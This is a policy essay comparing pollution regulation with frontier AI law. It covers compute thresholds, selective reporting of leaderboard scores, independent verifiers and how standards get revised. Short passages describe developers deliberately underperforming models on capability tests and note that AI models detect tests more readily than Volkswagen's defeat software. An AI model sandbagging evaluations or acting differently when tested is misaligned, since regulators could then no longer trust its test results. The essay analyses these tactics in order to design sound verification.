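The most prominent number in frontier AI law determines whether the law applies, so a developer would game it by staying below it. To stay below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer could leave disputed operations out of the total, such as those used to generate training data. It could also use less compute for training and more for running the finished model, much as a factory could avoid a river monitor by moving downstream of it.

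A common approximation for running a language model is:

compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, an answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes 5 × 10<sup>16</sup>, a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning will often let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't add to the training count. If that count was 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the bill would not cover the model however long it reasoned.

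Developers have good commercial reasons to use more computation this way, so the shift alone is not evidence of gaming, but it still weakens the trigger. King points out that the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods produce the same capability from fewer operations, dangerous models could fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. King would allow changes in both directions.

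If developers deliberately stay under a threshold, their models should cluster just below it. Economists look for this kind of clustering, which they call bunching, to detect people who adjust their income to stay in a lower tax band. The test works well with millions of taxpayers, but few companies train models near 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose 12 models came within a factor of two of the threshold and 9 of them were below it. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, there would still be about a 7% chance of 9 or more landing below, so this result would be weak evidence of avoidance. Errors in outsiders' compute estimates would make avoidance even harder to detect.

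A leading developer also has little to gain from staying below the threshold. The bill's lowest tier requires only reports on new models and on incidents, and releasing a weaker product would probably cost more than writing those reports. A company whose planned model would only just exceed the threshold has more reason to stay below it.

The FRONTIER Act's tests of company size leave a larger gap, because a developer meets them only if both its revenue and its spending exceed set thresholds. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still escape the top tier. It would also escape the middle tier, which has a revenue test too, so it would need neither a safety framework nor an auditor.

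Such a company may not be gaming the law. Few businesses would turn away billions of dollars in sales to avoid hiring a verifier, and the bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending, which makes it harder to get around the thresholds by splitting a company in two. But a developer that used its best models only for its own research could stay in the lowest tier for years, and the public would know little about those models. King proposes covering any developer that crosses either threshold. That could bring in a large retailer that trained one frontier model, but this seems a smaller mistake than missing a $12 billion laboratory.

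### The best of 27 versions

The best-documented gaming of AI tests concerns popularity rather than safety. On LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and say which is better. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of one of them, Maverick, that differed from the released version. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters.

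LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which quotes the interview, reports that he had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so his account is probably not first-hand.

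As with Volkswagen, the tested product differed from the one customers got, although Meta's leaderboard entry had the word "Experimental" in its name. The difference came to light in a similar way, because anyone could download the public model and test it.

A developer can inflate its score even without customizing a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that LMArena let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but one of their experiments is hard to dismiss. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

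Only chance separated the two copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if those are 95% margins. The expected best of *n* independent scores rises with *n*, and for 27 scores it lies about two standard errors above the average:

expected gain ≈ 2.0 × 11 = 22 points

A developer could therefore gain about 22 points by entering the same model 27 times. Meta's versions presumably differed, which would give it a wider range of scores to choose from. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, and nine other models ranked between them.

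Developers can also train a model specifically for a test. In another experiment, the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's final training from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on a similar benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Selective reporting would work equally well on a safety test. Take a limit of 1 usable answer per 10,000 requests for weapons help, and suppose that a model's true rate is 3 per 10,000. In one test of 10,000 requests, it has about a 20% chance of producing no more than one usable answer and passing. If the developer runs the test ten times with fresh requests and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 89%:

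1 − (1 − 0.20)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89

A developer subject to a capability threshold would want its model to score low. It could hold back the model's performance, for example by giving it poor tools or too little time to reason, and the report might still look complete. To detect this, a verifier would have to repeat the test with better tools.

### Promises that are hard to break

A duty can fail even when nobody falsifies a measurement. SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework that it writes itself. ARI, which campaigns for stricter rules, argued in November 2025 that nothing in the law stops a company from declaring, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. ARI's first example is a worst case, because a framework that blunt would embarrass any company that needs to keep customers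 and staff, while vague wording attracts much less attention.

Larger fines could make vague promises more attractive to developers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 10% chance of falling short of a promise. The state can prove the breach nine times in ten if the promise contains a precise number, but one time in ten if it mentions only "appropriate measures".

| Fine for a breach | Expected cost of a precise promise | Expected cost of a vague promise | Saving from vagueness |
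|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $90,000 | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| $100 million | $9 million | $1 million | $8 million |

When a developer writes its own safety promise, a heavier fine for breaking it gives the developer more reason to keep the promise, but also more reason to word it so that nobody can prove a breach. A paper mill can't write its own limit this way, because the regulator sets the number in its permit.

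Southern Water exploited a sampling rule in the Environment Agency's guidance that counted a missing sample as a pass. SB 53 has the same flaw, because a developer can avoid breaching a commitment by not making it.

Published frameworks are vague in places. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found this of Anthropic's in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law's penalties can hardly explain that vagueness. Developers may also be vague because they don't know how to measure the danger.

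A better test of the incentive would compare each developer's framework before and after the law applied, and count the promises precise enough for an outsider to check. It would be good evidence of gaming if precise promises disappeared only from the frameworks of companies the law covers. Another sign would be a company announcing figures elsewhere but keeping them out of its framework. OpenAI announced its 35-second limit six months after publishing its governance framework, so whether the next version includes that limit will be a small test.

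The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would reduce the largest developers' incentive to promise little. Middle-tier developers would face only a compliance audit, so they would still benefit from promising little, subject to any minimum requirements the government sets.

Southern Water's case is also evidence for broad duties. Ofwat found that the company had misreported its results, lacked adequate systems of planning and control, and failed in its general duty to deal effectually with sewage. Although the sample record was corrupted, the process duty and the principle gave Ofwat grounds to act without establishing that any particular works had exceeded its discharge limit.

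About 65 of the company's smallest works had no numeric limits, only written conditions about maintenance and operation. The company had no need to fake samples there, but nobody could later recalculate how many of those works had failed, so they don't show that it would have behaved better without numbers.

### Remedies that carry over to AI

Continuous measurement has the clearest record against gaming by date, since Zou found no gap at monitors that ran every day. It was also fairly cheap. EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily monitoring and $21,000 with monitoring one day in six, so extending daily monitoring to the roughly 600 sites that monitored less often would have cost about $12 million a year. For AI, a data centre could log how many chips each training run uses and for how long. A developer would find it harder to omit a run from a continuous log than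 from a declaration it writes afterwards, although the log would miss computing done elsewhere.

Tests for dangerous capabilities take too much time and expertise to run continuously, and safeguards can change between tests. Unannounced tests can partly substitute for continuous testing. Suppose a developer loosens its filters on one day in 20 because customers complain about refusals. If it knows the test dates, it can avoid loosening the filters on those days. If a verifier tests on random days instead, it needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of testing on at least one day when the filters are loosened (0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.05).

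Unannounced sampling works only if staff don't know the dates, and Southern Water's staff had a list of them. The Environment Agency says current rules require companies to keep sampling teams separate from the staff who run the works. The agency also accompanies some samplers and has begun to take its own samples as a check. An AI verifier could hide its tests by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to it. This would work for testing filters on a public service, but a full capability test usually needs the developer's cooperation.

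Missing results are easier to deal with. English water companies must now reschedule a sample if nothing is flowing, so a company that stops the flow to avoid a test only postpones it. An AI regulator could require developers to register every safety test before it starts, publish all the results and repeat any test they abandon. Singh and colleagues proposed similar rules for Chatbot Arena, which would stop developers from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on how many private versions they could test at once, perhaps three. A regulator could also list the subjects on which safety frameworks must make a measurable commitment, and treat a missing commitment as a failure to comply.

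Independent measurements revealed both the air-quality gap and Volkswagen's software. The satellite measured air pollution on days when the monitors were off, and the university researchers drove the cars on real roads. EPA then added screening for defeat devices to its own checks. Outsiders can test a public AI model in a similar way, and regulators could require that the version verifiers test be the one customers use. Varying the test conditions will probably help less than it did with cars, because AI models are much better at detecting tests than Volkswagen's software, which monitored the steering wheel.

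Outside measurement can also be unreliable. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that air pollution dropped around the time Chinese cities signed other contracts with the firms that ran their monitoring stations, which raises doubts about the firms' independence.

If a developer uses a model only internally, nobody outside the company can rent or download it. The closest precedent is Southern Water, where the evidence came from about three million emails and attachments that the company searched after Ofwat demanded documents. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to a developer's records and operations, but only for developers in the top tier, which a company with no revenue never enters.

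## What checking and enforcement cost

Daily monitors, unannounced tests and outside verifiers all cost money, and how much a regulator has to spend depends partly on how lawmakers wrote the duty. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and principles, the open-ended duties that Kaplow calls "standards". A rule usually costs more to write, because officials have to work out its content in advance. A principle costs more to apply, because each company has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again if there is a dispute.

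### When a rule pays for itself

A rule is therefore worth its higher writing cost if people apply it often enough:

break-even number of applications = extra cost of writing the rule / saving per application

Suppose a numeric limit costs $50 million more to write than a duty of reasonable care, and saves $100,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees each time someone applies it. It breaks even at 500 applications. At 50 applications it loses a net $45 million, and at 5,000 it saves a net $450 million.

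Kaplow counts both lawsuits and people's efforts to interpret the law before they act as applications of the law, so a company that asks its lawyers whether it may release a product is applying the law. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. If a court decides what a principle requires only after people have acted, the principle can guide only those who guess the requirement correctly.

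### Half a million permits and a handful of developers

Water pollution law easily passes the break-even test. ECOS's *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025), a compilation by an association of state environmental agencies, counts 502,435 facilities with federal water-discharge permits in fiscal 2024. But that total overstates how often regulators apply numeric limits. EPA's *Annual NPDES Noncompliance Report (NNCR)* (2026), a set of training slides, distinguishes individual permits from the rest. Individual permits have discharge limits and require facilities to report readings regularly. Most of the others are general permits, which cover many similar sites.

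A better figure is about 46,000, the number of facilities UPI (2022) gives for an EPA campaign to improve compliance with water permits. According to *Clean Water Act Enforcement* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the campaign's target concerned individually permitted facilities. If each facility reported once a month, regulators would compare readings with limits 552,000 times a year. Saving about $90 per comparison would recover $50 million in one year. EPA has to write separate limits for many industries, so its total writing cost is much higher than for one rule, but the savings would still cover it quickly.

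Frontier AI has few developers. Suppose five fall in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, and each gets a verifier's report every six months. At those 10 applications a year, the $50 million limit would take 50 years to break even. By this reasoning, AI law should rely on principles.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the result is very sensitive to what counts as an application and how much each one costs:

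| Assumption (all figures invented) | Break-even point | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 verifier reports a year, saving $100,000 each | 500 applications | 50 years |
| 200 decisions a year on training, internal use and release, saving $100,000 each | 500 applications | 2.5 years |
| 10 verifier reports a year, saving $2 million each | 25 applications | 2.5 years |
| A simple rule that costs only $200,000 extra to write, applied 10 times a year and saving $100,000 each time | 2 applications | About 10 weeks |

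Developers update their models repeatedly, so even five companies can generate many decisions. Each decision can also be expensive, because checking whether a developer's safeguards are adequate may take biologists, security specialists and weeks of testing. A clear limit could avoid much of that expense. But a rule that takes two and a half years to break even is not worth its cost if it will be obsolete after one year.

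The last row matters most for lawmakers deciding what rules to write now. A limit on dangerous capability would be expensive to write because researchers would first have to establish how test scores relate to harm. A rule that training machines must have no internet connection would need far less research. The small number of developers is a reason to be careful about rules that are expensive to write, but it is hardly a reason to avoid rules that need little research.

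Principles also create costs through uncertainty, because a developer has to guess what "reasonable care" requires. If a court later decides that the developer should have done more, it may have to withdraw a product and rebuild the safeguards, which costs much more than building them properly at the start. If the developer guesses too high, it spends money on precautions nobody required.

A large company can also try to influence what the principle comes to mean. One of five AI developers can change what courts regard as normal practice in its industry, while one paper mill among thousands can't. If all five developers expect a court to compare them with one another, each has less reason to be the first to adopt an expensive precaution. A numeric limit already in the law doesn't change with their behaviour, although the companies will certainly lobby over it beforehand.

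Weak regulators complicate the choice most. Kaplow assumes in his comparison that someone will apply the principle competently. A regulator that can't afford experts will rarely apply it, and the law will look cheap because it is rarely enforced. But such a regulator will probably write bad rules as well, so its best options are simple rules or rules that another body has already worked out.

### How permits make proof cheap

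A mill with a numeric permit supplies most of the evidence against itself through the readings it must report. According to EPA's *Overview of the Quarterly NPDES Noncompliance Report (NNCR)* (2026), the agency's system generates a violation when a reported reading exceeds the permit limit, a report is more than 30 days late, or a required value is missing. Missing data therefore normally counts against the polluter, whereas Southern Water benefited from its missing samples.

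Without self-reporting, officials would miss most violations. States and EPA inspected or otherwise monitored about 1 in 13 permitted facilities in fiscal 2024 (38,305 of 502,435), according to ECOS.

Under strict liability, an official with a reading above the limit also doesn't have to pay for an expert on how a careful mill would have behaved. Veolia's neighbours in Victoria, by contrast, had to prove which measures were reasonably practicable.

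People outside government can also use the readings. EPA publishes the violations online with weekly updates, so a fishing club can look up the mill upstream. The Clean Water Act lets a citizen sue the mill after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the case. If the polluter loses, the court can order it to pay the citizen's legal costs. A small group can more easily afford such a case when the defendant's own reports prove most of it.

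All this depends on honest reporting. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) lists protecting the integrity of self-reported data among the purposes of the agency's criminal programme. One of the agency's main cases in fiscal 2025 was against the truck maker Hino Motors, which had falsified emissions data for years. Hino agreed to a civil penalty of $525 million, and a court imposed a criminal fine of over $521 million.

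AI law could copy this arrangement for the few quantities that suit it. Each month, a developer could report how long each emergency halt took in its drills. If the limit were 35 seconds, a report of 50 seconds would prove a violation, and so would a missing report. SB 53 has no comparable way to check whether developers follow their frameworks. ARI complains that without systematic verification, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general, and says officials may therefore enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

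### Violations that nobody punishes

Even when violations are easy to prove, officials may not act on them. For decades, more than 20% of facilities with Clean Water Act permits were in "significant noncompliance", EPA's term for the more serious violations, according to WaterWorld's *EPA announces major improvement in CWA compliance*. In 2018, EPA and 47 states agreed to halve the rate within five years. By EPA's figures, it fell from 20.3% in fiscal 2018 to 9.3% in fiscal 2023. If about 46,000 facilities were still covered, roughly 4,300 remained in significant noncompliance.

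The improvement shows that attention from regulators can make a large difference even when the limits stay the same. But it probably overstates how much cleaner the water became. EPA's most serious category of violation includes failing to submit certain reports on time as well as exceeding a limit badly or often, so some facilities may have left that category by submitting overdue reports.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) uses EPA's own database and comes from the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter enforcement. In January 2026 the database listed 3,001 facilities whose significant noncompliance dated back at least three years. Over the previous year, EPA or a state had taken enforcement action against only 2% of facilities with water violations. The Justice Department filed 16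 civil lawsuits against polluters across all environmental statutes in the year after President Trump's second inauguration, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year.

EPA reports the same period as a success. It concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and assessed over $652 million in civil penalties. Both accounts can be accurate, because EPA's total includes administrative cases settled without going to court and its fiscal year began almost four months before the inauguration. About $600 million of the penalties came from three settlements over illegally imported vehicles and engines. That leaves roughly $50 million for more than 2,100 other cases, an average of about $25,000 each.

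Nearly 40% of the administrative cases EPA settled between the inauguration and the end of September 2025 involved accident plans for chemical sites or drinking-water rules. The Environmental Integrity Project found no increase in cases over pollution limits and permit requirements at industrial plants. In fiscal 2025 EPA also concluded more than 300 cases under a rule that includes a duty on water systems to submit inventories of their pipes. Officials who need to close many cases may prefer those where a document is missing. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to pursue late reports rather than dangerous models.

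Politics also affects enforcement. A March 2025 memo required a political appointee's approval for enforcement actions that would unduly burden energy production, and a December memo instructed staff to prioritize helping companies comply over enforcement. No form of duty prevents this, but violations of a numeric limit can stay on record even when officials do nothing, which is how an advocacy group could count 3,001 long-term violators. If every permit had required only "reasonable care", there would be no such list, and a later administration or a citizen would have to start each investigation from scratch.

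### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Governments that can't afford enough inspectors often rely on private auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, takes pollution readings and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether changing who chose and paid the auditors would make them more honest.

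On paper, the original system already had strong safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports and void that auditor's reports on other plants. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking the readings at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

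The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the original system, while the rest got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
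- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the original system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of those plants. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. A report just under the limit attracts less suspicion than one showing an unusually clean plant.

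Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings under the original system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to about 5%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants at least once.

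The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an assigned auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe. And if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work.

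### More inspections, chosen at random

A second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), tested the regulator's own inspections. It doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly.

The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials had chosen themselves. Officials had been concentrating on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Using a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

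That figure comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the direct finding that compliance barely changed. The researchers also found that officials had poor information about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random checks therefore worked well on auditors and badly on plants, but the results don't conflict. In the audit experiment, randomness kept plants from choosing lenient auditors and kept auditors from knowing which readings someone would repeat. In the inspection experiment, random selection sent officials to plants they already had good reason to think were fairly clean.

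An AI regulator can use both lessons. Because it can visit every frontier developer, its officials mostly have to decide which models and safeguards to examine closely. They should base that decision on evidence from incidents, whistleblowers and earlier tests, but choose at random which parts of a verifier's work to repeat. Discretion carries a political risk, since officials could use it to ignore a favoured offender. A minimum number of checks for every developer would limit this risk.

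### Who should choose and pay AI verifiers

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose its own licensed verifier, much as Gujarat's plants chose their certified auditors. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's leaked draft, which does not require evaluators to be licensed, would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but the evaluator would still know that it could lose next year's contract over an unwelcome one.

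Charlie Bullock objects that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price, which describes quite well what happened in Gujarat. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the system of licensed independent verifiers, argues instead that under the FRONTIER Act verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". Competition would then reward good work because lenient verifiers would lose their licences.

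A revocable licence answers part of Bullock's objection, but the threat of revocation works only if someone regularly finds out which reports are false. Gujarat's regulator could already revoke certificates, and auditors still reported false compliance in more than a quarter of readings. Repeat visits there identified false reports within days. Without similar checks, an AI regulator might not learn that a verifier had been lenient until a model caused serious harm.

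It is also harder to revoke a verifier's licence when there are few others. If three organisations can test frontier models for biological risks and one loses its licence, the other two may not have enough staff to take over its clients. The verifier would know that the government would be reluctant to punish it because it could not be replaced.

A version of the Gujarat reform would be feasible for AI. The government could charge each large developer a fee, assign verifiers and pay them from the pooled fees. A second team could then repeat part of each verifier's work. If one in ten of a verifier's many findings were false, a random check of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88). The second team would have an advantage over the engineers in Gujarat, because a plant's waste water changes from day to day, while a developer can store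 a model and give both teams exactly the same version.

Developers could object that random assignment might give them a verifier that doesn't understand their systems or that also works for a competitor. The government could assign only qualified verifiers without conflicts, but there are so few that the choice might not be very random. A verifier may also need months to learn a developer's systems, so the government could assign it for two or three years. It would keep most of its independence if the developer couldn't dismiss it during that time.

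A larger difficulty is that a FRONTIER Act verifier would decide whether risk mitigation is "adequate", and that judgment would be hard to prove wrong. Gujarat's auditors reported concentrations, so an engineer could show that a reading was false. But if a second team of verifiers called the same safeguards inadequate, the first could say that its professional judgment differed. Repeat checks would work much better on the measurements behind the judgment, such as how many hours a filter withstood attack. The government should therefore require those measurements in every verifier's plan, even if the final standard remains a principle.

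Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Still, AI developers have the same reason to prefer lenient auditors, and much more money at stake. Paying auditors from a central pool seems worth adopting from the start, because auditors who already depend on developers for their income would have a reason to resist the change later.

### What the enforcers of AI law can do

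The European Union has the strongest powers so far. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Refusing access or giving inaccurate information can itself lead to a fine.

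The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. US state penalties are far smaller. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

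Suppose obeying a duty would delay a product by a month and cost the developer 50 million, in either currency. A single $1 million fine, even if certain, would be far less than the cost of complying. A €600 million fine would outweigh that cost if the developer thought it had more than a 1 in 12 chance of paying it. State law may still influence developers through bad publicity or the combined penalties for several violations, but its fines alone are weak deterrents for companies of this size.

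In the year before its formal powers began, the AI Office helped companies implement the rules and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It still prefers to start with these dialogues and may use its formal powers if they don't resolve its concerns. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Dialogue suits a law made largely of open-ended duties, because the Office and the developer can work out together what a duty requires. But unless the Office publishes its conclusions, the next developer has to repeat the discussion. By Kaplow's reasoning, publishing an interpretation spreads the cost of working it out over every later application.

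The Office also has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an advisory panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Businesses that build products on another company's model can report suspected breaches by that model's developer. These channels give the Office information that a developer may have left out of its own reports, but investigating a tip still takes staff who can test a frontier model. The Commission warns that enforcement depends partly on member states giving adequate resources to their national authorities, which police many other AI systems.

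## How standards are revised

Strict enforcement does little good if the standard is out of date. A numeric limit reflects what regulators knew when they wrote it, and it stays the same until someone revises it. Environmental law sets many deadlines for revising limits, and regulators have missed a large share of them.

### Discharge limits from the 1970s

Congress expected the Clean Water Act's industry limits to tighten as equipment improved. EPA bases the limits on what well-run plants discharge, so they should fall as those plants get cleaner. In the paper mill example, good mills averaged 10 milligrams per litre, which gave a daily maximum of 31. If newer equipment cut that average to 4 and the variability stayed the same, the calculation would give a maximum of about 12. But a mill that discharged 30 would still comply until EPA repeated the calculation.

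The Act requires EPA to review some of these limits every year and others at least every five years. EPA has set limits for 59 industries. According to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Outdated Federal Water Pollution Control Standards*, written around 2023, the agency had last updated the limits for 40 of them at least 30 years earlier, and 17 of those dated from the 1970s. The limits for oil refineries date from 1985 and those for fertilizer plants from 1986. The group wants stricter limits and represented the organisations that sued EPA over seven industries, but anyone can check the dates. (The challengers told the court that all seven sets of limits were at least 30 years old, although the group's own list dates the one for pesticide plants to 1998.)

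EPA's method of choosing which limits to revise helps explain their age. EPA first ranks industries by how much they pollute, then looks closely at only a few. GAO's *Water Pollution* (2012) found that EPA had repeatedly screened 58 industries since 2003, examined 12 further and picked 3 for new or updated limits. At the screening stage, EPA mostly ignored whether better treatment equipment had become available.

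That omission matters because the benefit of a new limit depends on how much pollution it would remove. Suppose one industry discharges 1,000 tons a year and modern equipment would cut that by 5%, while another discharges 300 tons and modern equipment would cut that by 60%. New limits would remove 50 tons from the first industry and 180 from the second, but a ranking by total pollution would place the first industry higher.

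In *Waterkeeper Alliance v. USEPA* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found EPA's refusal to revise the seven sets of limits unlawful, partly for this reason. It held that EPA must review every industry's limits and consider advances in technology. But it also held that EPA need not revise a limit merely because it is out of date, and that a lack of resources can justify leaving it unchanged. The environmental groups therefore won a right to a better explanation, but not to new limits. Even that right was still uncertain in November 2025, when the court gave EPA more time to seek a rehearing, according to Inside EPA's *9th Circuit punts rehearing deadline for ELG revision ruling* (2025).

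A change of government can also undo a revision in progress. EPA proposed new limits for slaughterhouses in January 2024 and later withdrew them (Bloomberg Law, *Groups Challenge EPA Refusal to Limit Slaughterhouse Pollution*, 2025). In December 2025 the agency postponed deadlines in its 2024 limits for power plants (EPA, *Effluent Limitations Guidelines and Standards*, 2025).

### Arsenic at 50 parts per billion

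The US limit on arsenic in drinking water stayed at 50 parts per billion (ppb) for more than 60 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2010) traces it to a 1942 Public Health Service standard. EPA adopted the figure in 1975, before anyone had classified arsenic as a carcinogen. In 1986 Congress told EPA to issue a new standard by 1989. It missed that date, agreed after a lawsuit to finish by November 1995, and then delayed again to study the health effects and look for cheaper treatment. Congress then set a new deadline of January 2001.

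Scientists could see that the limit of 50 ppb was too high well before they could agree on a replacement, because the evidence was hard to interpret. EPA's risk estimate relied on a study from Taiwan, where people probably also ate more arsenic in their food. Most of the cancer data came from people who had drunk water with several hundred ppb or more, so scientists had to infer the effects of much smaller amounts. In 1999, a National Academy of Sciences report concluded that the limit did not protect public health and should be lowered as soon as possible, as EPA acknowledged, but it did not recommend a specific number.

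Cost was the other obstacle. EPA judged that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 ppb, proposed 5, and settled on 10 because it thought the benefits of going lower did not justify the expense. It estimated that the 10 ppb limit would cost $181 million a year and prevent 21 to 30 deaths a year from bladder and lung cancer:

cost per death prevented = $181 million / 21 to 30 deaths ≈ $6 million to $9 million

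The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, put the cost at $600 million a year, or $20 million to $29 million per death prevented. Neither figure counts the non-fatal cancers and other illnesses prevented, so both overstate the cost of the health benefits. But a regulator who accepted the utilities' estimate would have had a much weaker case for acting. EPA also estimated that households in small towns would pay up to $327 a year, compared with at most $32 for those on larger systems.

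EPA issued the arsenic rule on 22 January 2001, two days after President George W. Bush took office. In March the new administration postponed it and asked three expert panels to re-examine the science, costs and benefits. EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History* records that the agency kept the 10 ppb limit that October, and water systems had to comply from January 2006.

EPA issued the new limit about 12 years after Congress's first deadline. By EPA's estimates, having the limit in place for those years would have prevented roughly 250 to 360 cancer deaths. This figure is crude, because cancers take a long time to develop and EPA might have chosen a different limit in 1989, but it shows that waiting for better evidence can also do harm.

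### PFAS limits under reconsideration

PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals, some of which researchers have linked to cancer and other illnesses. EPA set its first national drinking-water limits for them in April 2024. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS, and 10 parts per trillion each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

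The rule also limits mixtures with a "hazard index", the sum of each chemical's concentration divided by its reference level. The index may not exceed 1. If water contains 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 6 of PFNA, each chemical is below its own limit of 10, but the index is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the water fails. The index addresses combined pollution, as when two mills each meet their own limit but the river they share fails its standard.

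Utilities had until 2029 to comply, but EPA began to reverse course after little more than a year. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* gives the sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | EPA announces that it will keep the PFOA and PFOS limits but delay them to 2031, and rescind the rest |
| September 2025 | EPA asks a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to strike down the limits it wants to rescind |
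| January 2026 | The court refuses |
| March 2026 | The court refuses to put that part of the case on hold |
| May 2026 | EPA formally proposes the delay and the rescission |
| September 2026 | The court hears arguments on the whole rule |

When the judges refused EPA's first request, they wrote that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). Jones reports that EPA had completed neither proposal by 21 November 2026, so the 2024 requirements still applied in full. Yet a utility with too much PFNA in its wells has to decide whether to buy treatment equipment for a limit that may disappear before 2029. The limit has not changed, but it no longer gives companies the certainty that is supposed to be the main advantage of a numeric limit.

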